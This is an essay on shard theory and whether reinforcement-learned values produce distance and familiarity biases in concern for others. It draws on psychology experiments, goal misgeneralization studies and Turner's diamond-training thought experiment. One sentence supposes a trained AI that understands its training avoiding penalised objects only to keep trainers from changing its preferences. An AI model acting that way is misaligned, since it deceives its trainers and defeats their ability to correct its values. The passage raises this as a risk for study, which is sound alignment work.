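# Shard theory and parochial concern: whether learned values favour familiar beneficiaries, and whether reflection widens them

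## What shard theory says a value is

Shard theory is an informal account of how people, and perhaps trained AI systems, come to have values. It holds that a value is a learned influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and strongest in situations like those in which the rewards came. A child, for example, earns smiles and thanks from particular people, such as a sister, a classmate or a neighbour. Values formed in such situations might extend only to the kinds of people met there, or they might come to cover strangers whom the agent will never see.

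Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published shard theory in 2022. They came to it from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described the theory as a perspective that looks for what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The human brain is the only known system that has learned to care about things like friendship and other people's happiness, so anyone who wants to build another has some reason to study how the brain learned to do so.

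### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions. The first is that the circuits of the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of the learning, start in a near-random state, like an untrained neural network. On this view, genes supply the learning rules and some simple reflexes, but no ready-made idea of juice, friends or justice.

Their second assumption is that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next and correcting itself when it is wrong. David Udell, who worked with Pope and Turner and wrote an early overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), gives the example of guessing what lies at the edge of one's vision before turning to look. Many such corrections produce a world model, the agent's learned picture of how things are and what its actions would lead to.

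The last assumption is that the brain learns by reinforcement. Inborn circuits beneath the cortex respond to a few simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue, and each response strengthens the mental activity that led up to it. These circuits can detect only sensory signs that tend to accompany a friend or a good deed, not the friend or the deed itself. Shard theory and its chief rival disagree mainly about how much social motivation the inborn circuits supply.

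### From a reflex to a plan

The standard illustration is a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby moves more or less at random until some juice gets into its mouth and the sugar activates its inborn reward circuit. This is a reinforcement event, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Many computations were running in the baby's brain at the time, and credit assignment is the process that determines which of them the reward strengthens.

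Nobody in the programme claims to know the brain's actual rule, but Udell guesses that the brain strengthens whatever was active over the last thirty seconds and was not active just before. Such a rule would strengthen stray twitches along with useful movements. The twitches don't lead to juice the next time, so they gain no further strength, while reaching for the pouch does lead to juice and keeps getting stronger. After enough repetitions the baby has a reflex, roughly "if juice is in front of me, grab it and drink."

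Meanwhile, predictive learning has been filling in the baby's world model, and the baby now has some sense that there is juice behind it, out of sight. One day it happens to turn around, sees the pouch, grabs it by the old reflex, drinks, and gets reward. This time credit assignment strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, and links the turning to the representation of juice behind the baby that preceded it. The tendency that used to depend on seeing juice now also depends partly on a belief about juice.

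Planning grows out of the same process. Predictive learning has already taught the baby what some of its movements will bring about, so a new kind of rule can form, such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it." The baby also has other tendencies, and they conflict. It turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back toward the juice, and gets neither. Dithering earns little reward, so learning favours whatever makes the baby settle on one course. Pope and Turner describe this settling as bidding, in which each active tendency pushes for or against a plan based on what the world model predicts the plan will lead to. A bid can be as simple as bringing the memory of juice to mind in situations where doing so has led to drinking before, and need not involve any reasoning.

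Pope and Turner think the baby comes to want juice itself, and not mainly as a means to reward. Reward changes the strength of the baby's computations, but those computations need not be about reward. Before the baby tasted the sugar, the active computation concerned a pouch, and the baby had no concept of a reward circuit that could have been active instead. The reward therefore strengthens a tendency to seek juice. If the child later learns of an electrode that would activate the same circuit without juice, this tendency won't push for using it, because it favours plans that the child predicts will lead to juice. Udell's everyday example is heroin, which most people avoid even though they know it would massively activate their reward circuitry, because they can foresee what would happen to everything else they care about.

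This part of the theory is contested. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the programme, objected in December 2022 that training on more and more varied tasks should remove tendencies that only loosely track reward, and so favour agents that aim at reward directly. In the discussion that followed, Turner gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that trained agents would base their decisions primarily on some close stand-in for reward, but about a 60 per cent chance that they would give reward at least some weight for its own sake, as he thinks people do.

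CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of Pope and Turner's work, replaces the juice with a friend's smile. The smile activates the reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. If the juice story is right, the resulting tendency is directed at the friend, not at the pleasant feeling the smile produced. The theory therefore allows that people can care about others for their own sake, though this does not yet settle which others they care about.

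### What counts as a shard

A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards and is more active in some mental contexts than in others. The baby's juice shard includes the rules for grabbing, turning around and planning, which belong together because they all helped bring about the same sort of reward. Each rule, such as "if the juice is in front of me, grab it", is a subshard.

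A circuit's mental context is the set of inputs that reach it at a given moment, and in a brain most of those inputs come from other parts of the brain. Udell speaks of "cognitive inputs" for this reason. Seeing a pouch can activate the juice shard, but so can remembering one or hearing the word. If context meant physical surroundings, shard theory would falsely imply that people care about their friends only when the friends are in view. Because a thought can supply the context, a letter from a friend can activate much of what the friend's presence would. It may do so less strongly, since the theory holds that a shard responds most to inputs like those that shaped it.

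"Value" is also broader here than in ordinary speech. Someone who reliably buys a doughnut when passing the bakery has a learned, context-dependent influence on their decisions, which in shard theory is the same kind of thing as their loyalty to a friend. Few people would list doughnuts among their values, so Pope and Turner preferred to speak of a "donut shard". *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), a sympathetic review by a participant in an alignment training programme, accepts that trained agents contain shards in this sense, but finds the definition so broad that it is hard to draw surprising and testable predictions from it about artificial agents. The review is more optimistic about drawing such predictions about humans.

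The juice shard influences a planner that the whole agent shares, but it has no beliefs of its own and makes no plans of its own. Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents, and they consider most of them optimisers only to the degree that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Udell, however, treats the large shards in an adult as capable enough that one can model them as parties to a negotiation. Turner calls a settlement that would fix one consistent set of priorities among them a "values handshake". The theory has mostly not explained how something like a thermostat becomes something like a negotiator, and Turner has agreed that the gap is substantial.

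### Near, familiar and impartial

Pope and Turner used shard theory to explain why people would rush to save a child drowning in front of them but do much less for a child far away. They also used it to explain why people favour their own group. These are separate patterns, since either can occur without the other.

Parochial concern is concern that is stronger for near or familiar beneficiaries than for others in equal need. For example, the residents of a street might collect money for a neighbour whose house burned down but ignore the same kind of fire in the next county. The neighbour is both closer and better known to them, so we cannot tell from this example whether closeness or familiarity explains their greater concern.

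Distance bias is helping someone less because they are not present. For example, a man gives his coat to a stranger shivering at his bus stop, but does nothing that evening when he reads about another shivering stranger two cities away, who is no different in any way he would care about. Familiarity bias is helping someone less because they are of an unfamiliar kind or group. A nurse has two patients with the same injury in adjoining beds and spends longer with the one who speaks her dialect. Both patients are nearby, so distance cannot explain the difference.

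Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. It does not require treating everyone alike. A medic who treats the worst wounded first, whichever side they fought on, is impartial even though she spends far more time on some patients than on others.

The two biases raise different problems for shard theory. Someone far away may be exactly the kind of person who was present when the shard formed. Only the sight and sound of them are missing, and a vivid enough thought might partly replace those. Someone of an unfamiliar kind can be seen and heard, but it is uncertain whether they resemble the earlier cases closely enough to activate a shard.

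### An informal research programme

Shard theory is not a worked-out scientific theory, and its proponents have mostly said so. Udell called it a research programme and wrote that it would probably fail, as such attempts usually do. He thought it was still worth pursuing because few people had studied how rewards relate to learned values, and the competing accounts also had little support.

Chan's appraisal of December 2022 broke the programme into nine theses:

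- agents are well modelled as made of shards;
- shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, not raw sensations or reward;
- active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped;
- the reward function is a poor guide to what an agent ends up pursuing;
- the more goal-directed shards gain control over time;
- the values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the order of its experiences and rather little on its architecture;
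- trainers can reliably shape those values by varying the rewards;
- the problem of an agent learning a different goal from the intended one needs no separate treatment;
- the theory is a good model of how humans come by their values.

The question of parochial concern depends on only some of these claims, chiefly those about what shards are, what they are directed at and whether humans have them. It does not depend on the claim that trainers can reliably shape an AI's values. Chan agreed that researchers should model the inside of an agent in more detail than "it maximises something." He doubted that shards were the right unit, since he knew of no precise definition and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. He also could not find any specific claim about how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine. Without weights, the theory can predict that concern falls off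 with distance or unfamiliarity, but not by how much.

In *Shard Theory* (2024), the pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice compared the theory with the psychology and neuroscience of learning and found that its emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning. ErisApprentice also found that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make people's learning of values less local than Pope and Turner suppose. If so, the values people learn in particular situations may be less tied to those situations from the start.

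Turner wrote little more theory after the first wave of posts. He later explained why to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had complained that shard theory was not even a hypothesis, only a new way of putting the common view that neural networks are bundles of heuristics. Turner said that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, that some readers kept telling him they already knew it without seeming to understand it, and that he was failing to get many of his intuitions across. He also decided to turn to experiments because theoretical progress seemed less important while he had not confirmed some basic suspicions, above all that real trained systems develop several goals that different situations activate.

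The result he cites comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a small neural network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. The researchers then moved it elsewhere and ran the network through about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A simple statistical model using only three distances in the maze predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps to reach it, and the researchers concluded that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. They also found eleven channels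 in the network that track the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

Turner regards this as strong evidence that trained networks learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. That seems fair for this network, and it is striking that nearness was one of the things that influenced its choices. But the network was trained to reach cheese, not to benefit anyone, and a system that picks a direction from a view of a maze has nothing like a person's ability to think about what is out of sight.

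## How rewarded encounters could produce concern for the near and familiar

In the 2022 post that CHAI summarised, Pope and Turner briefly explain why people favour those near them, under the heading "Altruism is contextual". They start from a thought experiment in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning. He argued that he ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. He then pointed out that the principle behind this judgement takes no account of distance, so anyone who accepts it has the same reason to help people in distant countries.

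Singer was writing about what people ought to do, whereas Pope and Turner ask what kind of learning would lead most people to ruin their shoes to save the child in the pond, but few to donate the price of the shoes to help a child far away.

### From a smile to a child in the water

They suggest that the reward may come from an inborn circuit that responds to smiles. It would be a crude detector beneath the cortex, triggered by roughly the right arrangement of features. They also suggest an inborn tendency to look at things with relatively large eyes, which would draw an adult's attention to children's faces.

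Suppose an adult helps a lost child at a fair find her parents. The child smiles, the detector responds, and the resulting reward strengthens the computations behind the decision to help. On another day, the adult smiles at a child and the child smiles back. Over many such encounters, children tend to smile when they are happy and safe, so Pope and Turner expect one subshard to form around making the child happy and another around looking out for the child's safety.

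As with the juice, they think these subshards come to be about the child rather than the reward. This matters at the pond, because a drowning child isn't smiling. The adult's world model predicts that the child will die unless someone wades in, so the safety subshard bids for wading in.

Most of the rewarded encounters happened face to face, so the child-shard responds most strongly when a child is in view. It responds less strongly when the adult merely knows that the child exists, and more weakly still to the knowledge that there are "some people hurting somewhere", because that thought includes no face and no particular child. Pope and Turner conclude that it is no great mystery why people care more when they can see the person in need.

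They use the same reasoning elsewhere. Turner says he is more inclined to make plans with his friends when he is already with them, because the fun that strengthened those friendships happened when they were together. They also apply it to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. On their account, an authority figure and an official-looking procedure activate obedience that people learned from parents and teachers. They don't claim they could have predicted how many participants would obey.

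All of these explanations assume that a shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Pope and Turner support this premise with introspection, intuitions about reinforcement learning and inferences from how people behave, and mention theoretical arguments that they leave out of the post. People's greater readiness to help someone in front of them is the sort of behaviour that might suggest the premise. If Pope and Turner relied partly on that behaviour to infer the premise, explaining the behaviour can't also count as a success for the theory.

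### An illustration with three cues

In a toy calculation, the strength of an agent's child-shard is the sum of three weights: 0.5 if the person in need is present, 0.3 if they are of a familiar kind, and 0.2 if the agent knows about the need. The weights and the adding rule are invented. In all four cases below, the agent knows about the need.

| Person in need | Presence | Familiar kind | Need known | Activation |
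|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, familiar | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Present, unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Absent, familiar | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Absent, unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent helps when the activation is greater than the burden of helping, measured on the same scale. If the burden is 0.6, the agent helps both people who are present and neither of the absent ones. An observer would see a strong distance bias and no familiarity bias, even though the shard is 0.3 weaker for people of an unfamiliar kind. The familiarity bias would show up only at other levels of burden. At 0.8 the agent helps only the person who is both present and familiar, and at 0.4 it helps everyone except the absent person of an unfamiliar kind. A study that looked at only one level of burden could therefore miss a real bias.

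This result also depends on the cues being added together. If they were multiplied, a missing cue could cancel the effect of the others, and familiarity might make no difference for people who are absent. Chan's complaint that the theory doesn't explain how bids combine therefore bears directly on which people an agent would help.

### Why a thousand strangers may count no more than one

Pope and Turner extend the argument to scope insensitivity, the finding that the amount people will pay to protect others barely grows with the number at risk. They suggest that the amount might grow logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase in the number of children at risk adds about the same sum. They think this happens because the altruism-shard formed mostly in encounters with one person at a time, which would not have trained it to influence decisions a thousand times more strongly for a thousand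 people. They doubt that the cause is an inability to multiply.

In the illustration, a thousand absent strangers of an unfamiliar kind score 0.2, the same as one, because none of the three cues depends on the number of people. The agent may know that a thousand is more than one, but this knowledge doesn't reach the shard in a form that affects its activation. If each stranger added 0.2, four would outweigh a drawback of 0.6. If the activation instead started at 0.2 and rose by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in the number of strangers, it would take more than ten thousand.

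This explains why the response might not be proportional, but not why it would be logarithmic instead of flat, or rise at any particular rate. Pope and Turner claim only that the shard's influence doesn't produce a proportional willingness to pay. The history they assume also has a gap, because parents and teachers often look after several children at once, and comforting three crying children may well bring more smiles than comforting one. If the number of people sometimes affected the reward, that number could have become a cue. The theory would then predict that people with more of this experience are more sensitive to numbers, at least to small ones.

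### The missing premise about groups

After explaining why people favour those nearby, Pope and Turner add in parentheses that the theory also explains bias towards the ingroup, the group a person belongs to. They give no separate argument for this. Their only argument is about children who are present and children who are not, and it doesn't mention which groups the children belong to.

The illustration shows that a familiarity bias doesn't follow from a distance bias. If we set the weight on familiar kind to zero and leave the other weights alone, everyone present scores 0.7 and everyone absent scores 0.2, whatever group they belong to. The agent still has a distance bias, but no familiarity bias. The theory implies a familiarity bias only if we also assume that the beneficiary's kind is among the cues the shard learned.

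If nearly all the children who smiled at someone shared an accent, a style of dress or a skin colour, credit assignment might have tied the shard to those features, because they were usually present when reward arrived. But the smile detector that Pope and Turner describe responds to a crude arrangement of features that children of any group have, and the subshards concern a child's happiness and safety, which are not specific to a group either. Whether the shard responds less to a child of an unfamiliar group depends on which cues became tied to it, and that depends partly on how varied the earlier encounters were.

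A further difficulty is that an ingroup often includes people one has never met. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's summary of Victorian opinion, that people owe more kindness to their fellow-countrymen than to others. Singer also quotes Paul's advice to do good to everyone, but especially to those "of the household of faith." Most Victorians never met most of their fellow-countrymen, and most Christians never meet most other Christians. Face-to-face rewards can't explain this loyalty unless they become attached to a label, such as "countryman" or "believer". The theory allows for this, since a thought can activate a shard, but how a label comes to activate one still needs explaining. Culture and imitation are the obvious candidates, and Pope and Turner list both among the parts of value formation that their post leaves out.

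Singer also observes that the categories to which people give moral weight vary across times and places. Many people once found it obvious that they owed more to members of their own race, but most ethicists today do not. This variation somewhat supports the missing premise, since it suggests that people learn which groups to favour. It doesn't show that they learn to favour groups in the first place, because an inborn readiness to take sides could also lead people to favour whichever groups their culture recognises.

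People often choose a smaller sum today over a slightly larger one tomorrow, but switch to the larger sum when both are far in the future. Pope and Turner suggest that short-term and long-term opportunities activate different shards. They admit that a full explanation must say why, and that they can't yet do this satisfactorily. The claim about the ingroup should carry the same caveat, because it also doesn't explain why ingroup members and outsiders would activate different shards.

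Pope and Turner say they want to avoid explaining ingroup bias by a complicated evolved hostility to outsiders. Their example comes from *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020), which used an evolutionary argument against favouring nearby victims as part of an appeal to donate. Pope and Turner object that "outsider" is a concept the brain has to learn, so genes can't specify in advance where in the brain it will be. Even if they are right, this only removes one explanation of ingroup bias and doesn't supply their own.

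### How much of the bias is about distance

In 1972, Singer compared a neighbour's child ten yards away with "a Bengali whose name I shall never know, ten thousand miles away". The two differ in distance, nationality and acquaintance. In 2004, Singer wrote that he knew of nobody who had disputed his claim about distance as such. His critics had objected to the idea that we owe as much to a stranger as to a neighbour's child. He also allowed that distance can affect how sure we are that our help will reach the right person and do them good. Someone who gives less for that reason is not necessarily biased by distance, since an impartial person would also prefer the more reliable way of helping.

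In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann note that nearness usually goes along with more direct information about the victim, shared group membership and a better chance of helping effectively. They tried to separate these factors in five experiments and found that distance by itself did not affect people's sense of obligation to help.

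This result leaves room for Pope and Turner's explanation, although it seems at first to remove the effect they set out to explain. Their explanation depends on the inputs that reach the shard rather than on physical distance, and more direct information about a victim is close to what they mean by seeing the child. On their view, a child on a live video call from another continent should move people more than a child next door whom they know of only from a neighbour's remark. The result does rule out the simpler idea that concern fades with distance itself. However, Nagel and Waldmann measured judgements of obligation, and people may feel equally obliged in two cases but help in only one.

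A small survey points in a similar direction. Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel ran it for a master's course, and one of their teachers published the results in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (Bauer, 2025). They asked 630 people whether they would help a child with life-threatening kidney disease, either by donating a kidney or by giving a third of their monthly income for two years. The child lived in the participant's neighbourhood, in the same federal state, or in a far-away country in the Global South, and the participant either knew the child or did not. Participants were about equally willing to help a child in their neighbourhood or their state, but less willing to help one in the far-away country. Knowing the child made no significant difference.

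In every version, participants only read a description of the child, so no child was present in the sense relevant to a shard. The greater distance within the country had no detectable effect, as the account would predict if presence is what matters. The drop for the far-away country must have another source. Participants may have responded to whether the child was of a familiar kind, or they may have doubted that the help would arrive, and the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations. The answers were also hypothetical. More participants said they would give a kidney than the money, and Göbbels and Hinkel point out that few people donate organs in reality.

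### What the explanation leaves out

Some readers thought the post treated people too mechanically. One objected that it ignores people's general ability to think. He argued that if you saw someone vandalising a friend's artworks, you would probably react strongly just because you understood what was happening, without having learned anything in particular about vandals.

Pope and Turner can answer that the world model predicts the friend will be upset, and the shard concerned with the friend responds to that prediction, even though nothing like it has happened before. But this answer makes their explanation of distance bias harder to defend. If understanding alone can move the friend-shard strongly, then understanding that a distant child is dying should also move the child-shard strongly. Their explanation works only if seeing the child contributes a good deal beyond what understanding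 contributes. In the illustration, this is the difference between a weight of 0.5 on presence and a weight of 0.2 on knowing about the need, but both weights were made up.

The same reader pointed out that a drowning child sets off many reactions besides a fondness for children. He listed care for anything alive, seeing oneself in the child, the sense of an emergency, and fear of guilt or of other people's judgement. Shard theory defines shards broadly enough to include most of these, so they don't refute it, but they make the specific history of smiles and lost children less important to the rescue.

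Fear of judgement also offers another explanation of why people help the near more. People who walk away from the child in the pond can expect others to be appalled, but they can expect nobody to notice if they throw away a charity's letter. If so, people may care equally about both children but face more pressure to help one of them. Comparing rescues that others would hear about with rescues that nobody would hear about would help tell these explanations apart.

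He also asked whether an adult without the smile detector would fail to care about children. The theory doesn't imply this, since Pope and Turner offered the detector only as a possibility, and a child's laughter or a hug could also bring reward. People blind from birth care about children without ever having seen a smile. But being able to substitute one source of reward for another so easily is also a weakness, because if researchers looked for the smile detector and didn't find it, defenders of the theory could name another source and keep the rest unchanged.

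### Explaining what everyone already knew

Pope and Turner anticipate the worry that they could explain anything in this way. They invent the claim that people become more timid, and so easier to sell things to, when tall sunflowers surround them. A shard theorist might look for rewards that could have produced this effect. Pope and Turner find pleasant associations with sunflowers, perhaps, but nothing that would have strengthened timidity near them. They conclude that no such shard exists and that the claim is false.

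The objector replied that someone determined enough could still invent a story to explain the sunflower example. Sunflowers might stand for nature, and nature for calm places far from school and work, where a person lowers their guard. This story is far-fetched, but it shows how little the example rules out. The theory requires a history of reward behind every shard, which limits the possible explanations when someone knows that history. For most adults nobody does, so anyone explaining a habit can imagine a suitable past.

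While writing the post, Pope and Turner also found an experiment on pigeons whose results seemed to go against their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. To their credit, they reported it there, but they added that they might have applied the theory wrongly. When another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, he was told that the theory is easiest to falsify through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. Since people's values depend on their individual histories, the theory doesn't rule out large ranges of values.

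Pope and Turner call their account of altruism a retrodiction, meaning that they derive an already known fact from the theory. A successful retrodiction shows that a theory fits the facts, but it supports the theory over its rivals only if the rivals made those facts less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that shard theory and an account based on evolved group bias each gave a 90 per cent chance that people help those nearby more readily. Observing this would favour neither account. Now suppose that the evolutionary account also gave a 90 per cent chance of familiarity bias, but shard theory gave only 50 per cent, because the kind of beneficiary may or may not have become a cue. Observing familiarity bias would then favour the evolutionary account by nearly two to one. Adding the missing premise, that kind did become a cue, would raise shard theory's figure, but an advocate who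 adds it only after seeing the bias can't claim the bias as support.

A prediction is a better test than an explanation given afterwards, because the person making it has to say which past experiences matter before seeing the result. One reader suggested that people who grew up with adults who reliably kept their promises should be more willing to wait for a larger sum of money, since waiting was rewarding for them in the past. A similar test is possible for distance bias. Volunteers on a telephone helpline spend years comforting people they never see, and their rewards come through a voice or a word of thanks. If Pope and Turner are right, this should narrow the gap between the volunteers' concern for absent people and their concern for people in front of them more than the same number of years in a soup kitchen would. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the people who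 choose each kind of volunteering. If the helpline's callers all came from the volunteers' own town, the comparison would not test familiarity bias. For that, researchers would need to compare people who differed in whom they had helped, not only in whether they could see them.

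## What makes a learned concern narrow or wide

A boy grows up in a valley where everyone speaks the same dialect. He earns smiles for comforting a crying cousin, bringing soup to a sick neighbour and finding a lost classmate. All of them need help and speak the dialect, so the smiles would strengthen a shard that responds to need, one that responds to the dialect, or one that responds to both. His rewards therefore don't settle whether he will care about someone who needs help but speaks differently.

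The three-cue illustration has the same problem. If we change its weights for presence, familiar kind and known need from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, a present, familiar person in need still scores 1.0. As long as an agent meets only such people, it behaves the same way and earns the same rewards under either set of weights. The difference shows when it meets an unfamiliar person in need, who scores 0.7 on the original weights and 0.95 on the new ones.

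Shard theory therefore doesn't by itself determine how broadly a shard applies. When the rewards leave this open, the shard's breadth depends on which concepts the learner has and which rules are simplest for it to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The rewards didn't favour colour over shape, but when the network then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

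Psychologists use a generalization gradient to describe how far a learned response extends to new stimuli. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, a review of research on scent training, describes this gradient as a bell-shaped curve. The response is most likely for the stimulus used in training, and steadily less likely for stimuli that are less similar to it. A wider curve means that the animal responds to a wider range of stimuli. The review notes that the same curve appears for complex stimuli if all their differences are combined into a single scale. For parochial concern it is better to keep separate scales for distance and familiarity, because a shard's curve could be wide on one and narrow on the other.

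### Variety

In a thought experiment, Turner describes how someone might train an AI to care about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complications of human values, and he admits he made up many details.

In Turner's story, the AI first learns about the world from a large body of data, including recordings of people walking over to diamonds because they want them. The trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond it can see. Later they set it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess games, and each time it finishes one it ends up near a diamond and is rewarded. A tendency that helps with mazes may be useless at chess, but every task ends with a diamond, so credit assignment strengthens the diamond-shard more than any other. Because this happens in so many settings, Turner expects the shard to become active in most situations.

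Suppose the agent in the three-cue illustration has helped people of many kinds and has met all of them in person. Every reward came when someone was in need, but often that person was not of a familiar kind, so credit assignment should move weight from familiarity to need. The people it helped were also always present, so nothing has reduced the weight on presence. Let the new weights be 0.5 for presence, 0.05 for familiar kind and 0.45 for known need.

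An unfamiliar person who is present now scores 0.95, only 0.05 less than a familiar one. An unfamiliar person who is absent scores 0.45, more than before but still 0.5 less than if they were present. If the burden of helping is 0.8, the agent helps both of the people who are present and neither of those who are absent. The familiarity bias has nearly vanished, but the distance bias is unchanged. A nurse at a port clinic might be like this if she has treated sailors from forty countries with equal care but hardly reacts to news of an epidemic in any of those countries.

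It is hard to say how much variety a learner needs. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game where the coin was normally at the far right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the network much more likely to pursue the coin itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many unfamiliar people a child would have to help to develop a wider concern.

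### Contrast

Variety alone might leave Turner's AI pursuing gems, shiny things or objects in general, since a diamond is all of these. His trainers therefore sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs, and penalise the AI for approaching. The AI then earns penalties as well as rewards for approaching shiny things, but only rewards for approaching diamonds. Turner wants the trainers to do this early, because an AI that already understood its training might avoid the sapphire only to stop the trainers from changing its preference for shiny things.

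Contrast has similar effects in animals. *SSCC TD* simulates an experiment in which Ivan Pavlov fed a dog after showing it a luminous circle but not after showing it a luminous square. The dog at first salivated at both shapes, but with enough training it salivated only at the circle. In *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, researchers taught mice to close their eyes at one tone and played them a lower tone without reinforcement. The mice then responded less to lower tones in general, however far the unreinforced tone was from the reinforced one. If human concern works similarly, a child who gets no thanks for helping one group of outsiders may become less responsive to other groups as well.

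Suppose a girl lives in a town with two communities. Her parents praise her for carrying an elderly neighbour's shopping, but scold her when she does the same for a woman from the other community. Both women needed help and were present, so the rewarded and penalised cases differ only in familiarity. Her weight on familiar kind should therefore rise. We assume it reaches 0.45, with 0.5 on presence and 0.05 on known need. The table compares her with an agent rewarded for helping many kinds of people in person.

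| Person in need | Rewarded for many kinds | Rewarded for own kind only |
|---|---|---|
| Present, familiar | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Present, unfamiliar | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Absent, familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absent, unfamiliar | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If the burden is 0.6, the girl helps a familiar person in front of her and nobody else. Her familiarity bias is now almost as large as her distance bias. These weights are invented, like the earlier ones, but the direction of the change follows from how contrast works.

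Only some contrasts show whether familiarity matters. A boy who offers his arm to a healthy neighbour and gets a puzzled look may learn that being a neighbour isn't enough to make help welcome. To learn whether it is necessary, he would have to help a stranger in need and see whether he is rewarded.

Contrast can also arise without anyone intending it. In discussing his story, Turner considered trainers who reward the AI 99 per cent of the time for cut gems and 90 per cent for uncut ones. He expected the AI to lean only somewhat more towards cut gems. A similar gap could easily occur between people. Someone who helps a foreigner may miss a word of thanks in a language they don't understand, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar gesture of gratitude. They would then find helping compatriots slightly more rewarding, even if the foreigner was just as grateful.

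How much this would matter depends on how learning responds to small differences in reward. One critic of Turner's story suggested that the shards that best match the rewards might gain exponentially more weight than the rest, in which case a small but consistent gap in reward could eventually produce a large familiarity bias. Turner was more inclined to think that the effect of such errors would be roughly proportional to how often they occur, which would make the bias from the missed thanks mild. The critic later said that his argument didn't depend on the growth being exponential, and neither had measurements to settle the matter.

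The critic was more worried about rewards given by mistake. If the trainers reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake, they strengthen a shard for things that look like diamonds, which may outweigh the shard for real diamonds when the AI meets another fake. Turner replied that many other rewards, such as those in video games and text adventures, would hardly involve that shard, so it would stay weak. The worry also applies to concern for people. Someone who is thanked mostly by people who display their distress may come to respond to the display. People who suffer quietly, or who show distress in an unfamiliar way, would then get less help, even from someone who had never learned to care about groups.

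### Available concepts

The concepts a learner already has affect which shard forms. Turner's AI learns what a diamond is before it receives any reward for approaching one, so the reward can attach to an existing concept. He also mentions putting a "diamond" label under the stone, so that the concept is more active when the reward arrives and more likely to end up in the shard.

Turner's critic compared the content of a shard to a sentence made from the learner's concepts. Even an AI that has the concept of a diamond needs further concepts to represent approaching one or producing one. On this account, learning favours short sentences, and a sentence's length depends on the available vocabulary. Turner replied that he already held this view.

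The boy in the valley may well recognise pain before he knows that other dialects exist. For him, "help people who are hurt" is a simpler rule than "help people who are hurt and speak as we do", which requires a distinction he has never had to draw. A child whose relatives constantly talk about "our people" already has a concept of the group, so the narrower rule is not much harder for her to learn. Adults can also do what Turner's label does, by bringing a particular concept to mind just as the reward arrives. A parent who says "well done for looking after one of our own" draws the child's attention to the group, while "well done, he was freezing" draws it to the need.

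The order in which a learner acquires concepts may matter too. Once the diamond concept guides decisions that earn rewards, further rewards keep strengthening it, and Turner thinks this gives it "job security" against concepts the AI learns later. If the same is true of children, a child who has spent years responding to need might learn the names of the local groups without her shard coming to depend on them. This is only a tendency, and a wide concern could still narrow if the rewards changed.

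People also learn what sort of rule to expect. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, participants who had learned three rules about consequences expected a new rule to be about consequences too. By analogy, a child who has mostly learned rules that apply only to one group may expect the next rule to apply only to that group.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how widely people think a rule applies. They showed 480 adults an island of invented creatures, which in most versions belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four creatures with ribbons, all from one group, and labelled each of them as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers in the other group and to a visitor of a third kind, a Zorg.

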